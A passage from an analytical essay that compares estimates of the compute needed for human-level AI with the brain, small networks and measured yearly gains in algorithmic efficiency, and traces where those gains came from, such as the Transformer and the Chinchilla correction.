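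Byrnes guesses that a computer would need far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer imitates neurons, and imitating a device is usually much harder than doing what the device does. A laptop takes vastly longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. Similarly, some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code that computes a sine wave. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. A nearly perfect software copy of it needed a 3 GHz computer, while rougher copies that played the same games ran on 25 MHz machines.

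In all these examples, the programmers knew what the original device was computing, but nobody yet knows what the parts of the brain that do the learning are computing. Byrnes assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from one learning algorithm, that this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep learning, that people can understand it, and that researchers will eventually find it. He says he doesn't "exactly believe" these assumptions and adopts them for the sake of the argument. If they hold, he thinks there is at least a 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million.

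He goes further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Using the lower count of synapses and assuming one operation each time a signal crosses a synapse, he estimates 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a "very conservative upper bound" for a human-level system. A high-end gaming graphics card of 2023 runs at about that speed. He gives 75% odds that a gaming computer could run such a system at human speed once researchers have had about three years to improve the algorithm.

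Training would also take little computation if it resembled growing up. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the corresponding ratio for AI is several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference, but he mentions one suggestion that a brain has room for millions of years of learning and people die long before they can use it.

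Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, expects even larger efficiency gains. Cannell quotes him as saying that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, and that its software isn't even 1% efficient. Byrnes quotes his guess that people could eventually run a human-level system on a home computer from 1995. Yudkowsky has also suggested that a superintelligence could get one running on a 286, a chip from 1982. But that chip is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed.

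Chess supports the view that brains are a poor guide to the minimum a task requires. Paul Christiano has observed that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes estimates that a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People didn't evolve to play chess, so they rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes. The same may be true of science and programming. Christiano thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he doesn't claim to know by how much.

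### What evolution had already done

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so comparing a child with a model that starts from random numbers may leave out most of the child's training. Cotra's report included an estimate that counted this evolutionary history as training. It put the computation done by the brains of all animals over that history at more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. By that standard, language models need extremely little computation to learn.

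The usual reply is that evolution could pass on very little information through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. The genome has one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, so it can't contain a trained network. It can specify which regions connect to which, how quickly they learn and what feels rewarding. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work out the necessary settings by trial and error.

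The small genome makes it unlikely that children are born with anything like a trained model, but the design may still have been hard to find. The fast Fourier transform fits into a few lines of code, yet programmers did without it until 1965. A good learning algorithm could be just as short and still take an immense search to discover. Like the training of a weather model, that search needs to happen only once, and every child since has learned without repeating it. The evolution objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that an efficient method exists, but it does count against the fourth premise, that researchers can find the method soon.

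### Moving data instead of doing arithmetic

Cannell accepts roughly the same figure for the brain, 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, but he thinks the comparison should count memory accesses rather than arithmetic. A synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place, while a graphics chip must fetch numbers from separate memory. According to Cannell, a 2022 chip could perform up to 10¹⁵ simple operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second. He estimates that a brain's memory accesses over 30 years also total 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes.

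Suppose a program that copied the brain's way of working needed 10²⁴ operations and 10²⁴ bytes of memory traffic. One such chip would take about 32 years to do the arithmetic and about 32,000 years to move the data. With 100,000 chips working in parallel, moving the data would take about four months, which would be a large training run.

The gap between people and models also shrinks if we count bytes moved instead of FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra's training involved 100 to 1,000 operations for every byte fetched, as Cannell's figures for chips suggest, it moved 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ bytes, which is within his range for a human lifetime. The brain's thousandfold advantage would then result mostly from counting FLOP, and a method that matched the brain's FLOP might be no cheaper on existing chips.

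Byrnes answered that a well-written program wouldn't need to move so much data to and from memory. He compared what people know with what language models store, and concluded that an adult brain holds only about 10 gigabytes of learned information. A gaming graphics card can read that much 100 times per second. Most memories also go unused until something triggers them, so the program usually wouldn't need to read them. Cannell objected that compressing memories that much would take extra computation, and that training would need around 1,000 graphics chips.

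Byrnes has since weakened his claim. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. The card could read that much data only ten times per second, and the data wouldn't fit into the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed. He stands by his overall odds. The disagreement depends on how the brain stores knowledge, which neuroscientists haven't settled. Carlsmith set that question aside by assuming that the computer has all the memory it needs.

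### Knowing what a thousand people know

Language models also learn much more than a person does. Cannell wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than anyone alive, though it seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. If it trained on 1,000 lifetimes' worth of text, as he estimates, it used about 2 × 10²² FLOP per lifetime of text, around one-fiftieth of what a brain uses in a lifetime.

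Byrnes finds something similar for running trained models. He supposes that a tenth of the brain's cortex does work like GPT-3's, and that a thought takes about a third of a second. GPT-3 then needs about a tenth as much computation per thought as the brain. These assumptions are rough, but the result suggests that if current AI is less efficient than people, the inefficiency is in how it learns.

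The case for crediting models with their extra knowledge would be stronger if developers could choose to leave it out. A competent engineer doesn't need to know celebrity gossip in 50 languages. But nobody has produced one by training a standard model on only the amount of text a person encounters in a lifetime, so the breadth seems to be partly a requirement of current methods. Byrnes sees the human advantage as the ability to work out unfamiliar tasks, which has little to do with the amount of stored knowledge. If he is right, the brain is evidence that this skill can be learned more efficiently, but not that everything in a large model can be.

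### Existence and dates

Yudkowsky, who expects the largest savings, didn't know whether approaching the human-level system on a 1995 computer would take closer to a hundred years or a thousand. He also rejected Cotra's attempt to predict AI's arrival from biological estimates, because he expected new methods to make such calculations irrelevant. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that no such change of method had occurred by then. AI arrived sooner than Cotra forecast because the existing approach used more compute and improved faster than she had assumed.

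Since 2020, no organisation has announced that it has found the brain's learning method, which is some evidence that the method isn't easy to discover. Cotra estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and it has become cheaper since. Many organisations can afford one, and any that found the method would have a huge commercial advantage. The method may still be possible, because most of these organisations were trying to improve language models and few were studying the cortex. Byrnes expects a first crude version would take another three to six years to become an industrial product, based on how long deep learning took in the 2010s. He doesn't say when the first version will come.

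### Models that learn from little

Small neural networks offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers can run them and count everything. Entrants in the BabyLM competition train models on a fixed collection of either 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers test the models' grammar and language understanding. In one test, a model is given two nearly identical sentences and passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. After the first round in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning designs had outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

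The winners needed less data partly because they used more compute. Entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked, and the organisers found after the 2024 round that models trained with more FLOP tended to score higher. That year's best design, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, so it trained on the same sentences in two ways. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

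Even so, training these models takes very little compute. A model with 100 million parameters that goes ten times through 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a billionth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. It can't write a program or explain a contract. The competition's results are good evidence that a model can learn grammar from far less text than large models are trained on, but it can't learn a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, from text that never mentions it.

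The more striking example is the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle-solving network with only 7 million parameters, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal presented in *Less is More* (2025). The network starts with a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers, updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the draft, and then repeats the procedure. She reported that it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the visual reasoning test on which Pathway's small model reached almost 30%, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several large language models of the time did worse. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried the model on puzzles it keeps secret and got slightly lower scores, about 40% and 6%.

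Each ARC puzzle comes with a few worked examples, which show coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model trains on the worked examples from the puzzles it will be tested on, but not on the answers to those puzzles. Its training uses about a thousand recoloured, rotated and mirrored versions of each example. A person can work out the rule from the examples on the spot, whereas this network has to be retrained for each new set of puzzles.

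*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), an analysis of the trained network, shows how closely it depends on that preparation. When the researchers replaced the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank or random one, the network solved nothing. It reached most of its accuracy after the first round of revision, which casts doubt on how much the repetition contributes. About 11 percentage points of the score came from running the network on a thousand variations of each puzzle and taking a vote. ARC Prize had reached a similar conclusion about the model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, after an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well in its place.

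A network that does one job with a tiny fraction of a language model's parameters is useful for that job. A pocket calculator has the same advantage at arithmetic, but it isn't evidence of how little data or computation a machine would need to learn to hold a conversation. The Tiny Recursive Model would be better evidence for the third premise if one trained copy could handle unfamiliar kinds of problem without first being trained on them, since people seem to need so little data to do that.

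## How fast the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen

Large models give more direct evidence than brains or small networks of how much compute AI could save, because developers keep matching old results with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely, even in work written for policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at roughly 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x.

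If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, efficiency gains of 3x a year would reduce that to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. At 60x a year, the same reduction would take less than 14 months.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One way to measure the gain is to choose a test and a score, then track over time the least training compute any model has used to reach that score. Hernandez and Brown did this at OpenAI for image recognition, using the score of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images.

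| Network | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44x |

A 44x efficiency gain in seven years is a doubling about every 16 months, or 1.7x a year. Commercial mixed-integer solvers improved slightly faster, doubling their speed about every 13 months on fixed hardware.

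Hernandez and Brown found faster gains on other tasks, over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched its predecessor at Go a year later with an eighth of the compute, and OpenAI cut the compute for its program for the video game Dota 2 fivefold in three months. The measured gain also depends on the score used for comparison. At a higher translation score, where the Transformer was compared with a stronger system from 2016, the gain was only ninefold.

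This method can't measure progress made before the first model reached the score. Hernandez and Brown think the first success often represents more progress than the later savings, because earlier methods might have needed an impossible amount of compute to reach it. Their figures also cover only the final training run, so they leave out failed experiments and automated searches for a good network design.

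### Fitting a formula to all the models

Tracking only the models that reach a given capability with the least compute leaves out most of the data. Researchers can use all of it by assuming a formula that links a model's capability to its training compute and its date, then fitting that formula to every model. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same compute, the difference counts as software progress.

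In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well language models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a gain of between 64x and 1.5x a year. They estimated a total gain over the period on the order of 22,000x, which corresponds to a halving roughly every 9 months.

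Predicting words well is a different ability from solving maths problems or writing programs. New models soon score close to 100% on tests of maths and programming, so no single test covers many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests to cover a longer period. It gives each of 179 models a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score on that test. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never given the same test.

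They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the software, meaning the training methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations. Meta trained the models in each comparison the same way, so compute is the main difference between them. The average value of *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed, *b* can be calculated for every other model, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Matching a year of that improvement with compute alone would require raising ln *F* by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means multiplying the compute by about 6, so the efficiency gain is about 6x a year.

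Because *k* is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated gain. The first two Llama generations have *k* values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply yearly gains of 5x and 4x. Llama 3.1 has a *k* of 0.12, which implies 20x. The estimate of *k* uses only 12 models, four from each generation. Ho and his co-authors distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, and they give an overall range of 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best software quality at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9x.

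### The estimate of 60x a year

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, returned to the simpler method for the institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10, 15 and so on), he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum was falling.

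The first model in Scher's data to pass 20 points was GPT-4, in March 2023. By July 2025, the compute needed to pass that threshold had fallen by 8.6x a year. For the other thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Scher reports a median of 16x and a weighted average of 57x, which he rounds to 60x in the title. The average gives more weight to the thresholds he trusts more.

The higher figure depends heavily on the threshold at 45 points, which is where the 30,000x comes from. The first model to reach it, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less. That drop did not come from a tenfold improvement discovered during the week. Leaving out this threshold would reduce the weighted average from 57x to about 25x but barely change the median.

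Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 44x, while the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered, and that it overstated progress because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. But he agreed that 3x a year was too low for this kind of progress.

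Scher also checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. Some of that saving is offset in use, because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model and writes many more tokens before it answers. Scher notes that this makes it more expensive to use than the larger model.

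After considering other studies, Scher estimated a gain of 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached his threshold of 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he predicted that the minimum would fall to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 29 September 2026. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the same date, a gain of almost 13x, so they disagreed much less about the next year than about the method. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the tests in its index, which would make 65 points a different target.

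### Catching up and going first

Scher measures catch-up progress, in which developers look for ways to reach a capability with less compute after someone else has demonstrated it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to results that nobody has achieved before. Catching up is easier because developers know that the goal is possible, may know how the first team reached it, and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. A single yearly rate is therefore unlikely to describe both kinds of progress.

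Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found this difference within a single dataset. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used the formula method but split software progress into three parts: improvements that all developers share, the lasting advantages of particular developers, and what is specific to each model.

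In the fit, multiplying the compute by ten raises a model from 50% to about 69%. Models from the last third of the period outperformed those from the first third by the same margin that 7.5 times the compute would have given. The midpoints of those two thirds are about 20 months apart, so the gain shared across developers is roughly 3.5x a year. Differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's used compute about 61 times as efficiently, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within a company, models near the top of the efficiency ranking were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

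For the best models, Mertens and his co-authors attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute, because the compute behind the top-scoring model in their data rose nearly 5,000x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates much slower growth for the industry's largest training runs, about 5x a year, or roughly 50x over the same period. The difference is probably due partly to which models were in the data. The best early one was Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. A shared gain of 7.5x is substantial compared with 50x growth in compute.

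Efficiency gains were much larger below the frontier. The least compute that any major developer needed to score 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses), a low score, fell 50x from January 2023. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000x. If these falls took the whole 26 months to March 2025, the rates are about 6x and 60x a year. The second rate is close to Scher's high estimate, which suggests that his estimate is at least partly right about how little compute anyone needs to repeat an old result. But the model that used the least compute, out of hundreds, may also be one that its developer tuned closely to the test.

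| Source | Period | What the researchers tracked | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Least compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Formula fitted to word prediction | 3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Formula, gains shared by all developers | about 3.5x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | to 2025 | Formula fitted to 38 tests | 6x |
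| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a low score, major developers | about 6x |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute for fixed index scores | 16x or 57x |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a low score, all developers | about 60x |

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

All these studies depend on how much compute each model took to train, which leading companies rarely publish. Wrong numbers can distort a trend, and so can missing models. Scher's data has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which came out before Grok 3 and plausibly reached the same threshold with less compute. If the trend for that threshold started with o1 instead of Grok 3, the fall would look less steep.

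Comparing models released close together can also give implausible rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Anson Ho, who led both studies that bear his name, uses this example in Epoch AI's newsletter to explain why he distrusts trends fitted to only a few models.

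The estimates also mostly leave out post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Public figures for its compute are scarce. Ho thinks the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and maths tests. If so, a study that covers only the main training run misses about two years of progress on those tests, at the 2024 study's pace of 3x a year. A study that counted the improvement but not the extra compute behind it would overstate progress.

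Differences between laboratories can also bias the formula method. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study treats software as equally good everywhere at any given date. If the laboratories with the best software also buy the most compute, comparing models from the same year overstates how much compute improves results. Less of the long-run improvement is then attributed to software, so the estimated gain from software is too low. The estimate is too high if the laboratories with the best software use less compute than their rivals.

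Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. His later study partly avoids the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within one developer's models. Mertens and his co-authors let efficiency differ between developers, but they also found 41x differences within companies, so even a single laboratory doesn't have one level of software quality.

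Ho's rough personal estimate is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It is higher than most published figures partly because it includes post-training. He also gives two comparisons that suggest a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which he converts to a gain of only 2x to 5x a year. And 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs, unless better data and the growth in scale explain much of the gain.

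The evidence better supports a severalfold fall in the compute needed each year than any particular rate. For repeating a known result, studies of recent models suggest that 3x a year is too low, and 10x to 20x is a reasonable guess. Estimates closer to the frontier are around 3x to 9x a year, and they are less informative about how much further software alone could take the best models.

### Amodei's 4x and the charge of double counting

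Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has access to figures that outside researchers lack. In 2025 he guessed that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes quotes him explaining that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Amodei starts from a 2020 figure of 1.68x a year from his team at the time, which is the AlexNet result of efficiency doubling every 16 months. He thinks the pace has since increased, and his estimate also includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips.

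Byrnes doubts that the improvements combine to produce as large a gain as Amodei suggests. A gain of 4x a year over seven years would be about 16,000x, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000x, even if progress was slower at first. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 come to less than 10x, excluding the Transformer and the right settings for training it.

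He suspects that part of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed. It then buys ten times as many, and delays in passing data between them reduce this to 40%. Its engineers find a fix that restores 60%. This is a real 1.5x improvement, and Amodei might count it as a multiplier. Multiplying it by the 10x from hardware gives 15x, but usable compute has grown only 10x, because the chips run at the same 60% as at the start.

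In Byrnes's second example, a new chip does arithmetic faster but less precisely. Engineers adapt the training method so that the model tolerates the lower precision, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. A forecaster who counts the chip's higher speed as hardware progress and this saving as software progress would count the same saving twice.

Neither of these improvements reduces the number of operations, so neither is a gain in compute efficiency. It is unclear whether Amodei's 4x includes many such improvements. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei included and admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has spent years doing so. Better data could also account for some of the difference. But since Amodei's figure covers more than compute, its closeness to the 3x from word-prediction tests is weak evidence that either number is right.

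### What it costs to use a model

Only a few organisations train large models, and everyone else pays to use them. Public data are better on the price of use than on the cost of training, because companies publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

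Prices can fall without any saving in compute, because a company may accept a smaller profit or buy cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of profits, the team looked only at open models. Anyone can download these and offer them as a service, so competition keeps the price close to the cost. The team then divided the fall in the price of using these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3x a year from better algorithms.

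*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that hardware improved by about 1.3x a year. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain beyond hardware was 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. Together, these make about 4.2x a year, so faster price cuts probably partly reflect competition or changes in what companies charge.

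The measured fall also depends on whether the price is per token or per test. Scher found that the price per million tokens at a fixed score fell by a median of 37x a year, compared with the 5x to 10x a year that Gundlach and his co-authors found for running a whole test. Newer models often write far more tokens per answer, so the price per answer can fall much less than the price per token. For this reason, Scher considers the price of completing the test a better measure.

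Using the best available model has become more expensive, even as older capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the price of running frontier models on the tests rose between 3x and 18x a year, as the models got bigger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. This is the same split as between catching up to a capability and reaching it first.

Tadepalli also combined four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3.2x from prices and a sixth each to the 2024 study of word prediction, a study of image recognition, and an estimate that excludes gains from scale. The result is about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. This is well below Ho's 10x, mainly because Tadepalli focuses on the compute needed to use models, since he wants to know how many more copies of an AI researcher a fixed set of chips could run. In his model of whether AI research could keep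 speeding itself up, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

### ARC-AGI-1, from thousands of operations' worth of money to cents

When Hernandez and Brown published their results, OpenAI observed that in some AI research, the first version of a new capability needs a great deal of compute and refined versions need much less. Progress on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, is the clearest recent example and the closest AI has come to a shift from brute force to efficiency.

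Language models' scores on these puzzles rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, quoted in Willison (2024). Then, in December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model, which scored 75.7%. Using 172 times as much compute raised the score by about 12 percentage points, to 87.5%.

The preview relied on what it had learned, including from ARC's public training puzzles, and used an unusual amount of compute on each new puzzle. Even this wasn't brute force in the strict sense. The largest ARC grids have 30 by 30 squares in ten colours, which makes 10⁹⁰⁰ possible answers, too many for any computer to try.

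In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified. How far the price had fallen depends on what the o3 preview cost, which is uncertain because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives $27 per puzzle at the lower compute setting, compared with about $5 for paying a person. Willison cites $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the same setting, or about $17 each. A few months later, OpenAI published prices for another expensive model, o1-pro. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, considered those prices a closer guide to o3's true cost, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. On that basis, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives about $200 per puzzle.

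| Basis for the o3 preview's price | Price per puzzle | Fall to $0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for the public puzzles | $17 | 32x |
| ARC Prize's figure for the lower setting | $27 | 52x |
| Price list of o1-pro | about $200 | about 385x |

The model and its compute setting are the same in all three rows, so the twelvefold difference between $17 and $200 comes almost entirely from the choice of price list. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published the number of operations per puzzle, so the fall in compute could be larger or smaller than any of these factors. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about 1.4x of the fall in price over that period, at Tadepalli's rate, and the rest is some mixture of fewer operations and different pricing. Gemini also scored 22 points higher, so comparing prices alone understates the improvement.

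The price per puzzle also leaves out training. If Google used more compute to train its model for this kind of reasoning, part of the saving comes from doing work during training that would otherwise be repeated for each puzzle. Total compute then falls only if people use the model enough to offset the extra training.

The price of a fixed level of ability didn't fall steadily, either. The Decoder reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released in 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, well below the preview version's score. A lower price for the released version is not an efficiency gain, because it solved fewer puzzles.

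Entrants in ARC Prize's own competition greatly reduced the price of solving puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The o3 preview had an estimated score of 4% at roughly $200 per puzzle, based on o1-pro's prices. Within a year, the top entry achieved a much better score at about a thousandth of the price. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the competition systems as "purpose-built", while the o3 preview was a general model that could also write programs and answer science questions. Much of the saving therefore comes from giving up abilities that the puzzles don't test.

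## Where the efficiency gains in AI came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that language models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than those of 2012 to predict text equally well. A gain of that size could come from about fourteen unrelated improvements that each halved the compute, or from one change of method whose advantage grows with the size of the problem, as the fast Fourier transform's does. Only the single change would resemble a shift from brute force to an efficient algorithm. The closest examples in AI are the move to the Transformer in 2017 and a correction in 2022 to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on.

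### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before 2017, most leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary in a fixed-size set of numbers, which it updates after every token. If a pronoun refers to a name 300 tokens earlier, the LSTM has to retain the name through 300 updates to use it in the prediction. A Transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token and compares the current token with all of them, so it can find the name in one step.

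For a text of *n* tokens, an LSTM performs *n* updates, while a Transformer makes about *n*²/2 comparisons. The Transformer is the newer method, but its computation grows faster with the length of the text, whereas the fast Fourier transform reduced growth from *n*² to *n* log *n*. The Transformer needs much less compute in training to reach the same prediction error. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which saves time on graphics chips but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

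### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a larger model and training on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that models following this rule were trained on far too little text, and trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, to show this.

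Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000x gain to its causes. To work out how much the correction was worth, they used the DeepMind team's formula for a model's error *L*, given *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

*L* = 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28 + 1.69

The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little text. The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. With 10²³ FLOP to spend, the two rules give very different models:

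| | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.056 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| Best balance | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.315 |

A model with the best balance would reach an error 0.427 above the floor with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the correction reduces the compute needed at this scale by a factor of about 7. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the factor is only about 1.2. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. The correction changed two settings of an existing method and added no new algorithm.

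### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and his co-authors also tested many smaller improvements through ablations. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. These models were very weak, since at the chosen error of 5.3 a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

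| Newer part | Efficiency gain over the older part |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a different way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the steps during training | under 1.05x |

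These gains don't multiply. When the team put back four old parts at once, the model needed only 1.33 times the compute, while multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. They also noticed that researchers who propose a new method usually report a larger gain than those who test it later.

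The whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency by 7.9x at this error level. The estimates for improvements that couldn't be tested come from other research: 2x for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four gains gives about 76x, and the 22,000x total is almost 300 times larger.

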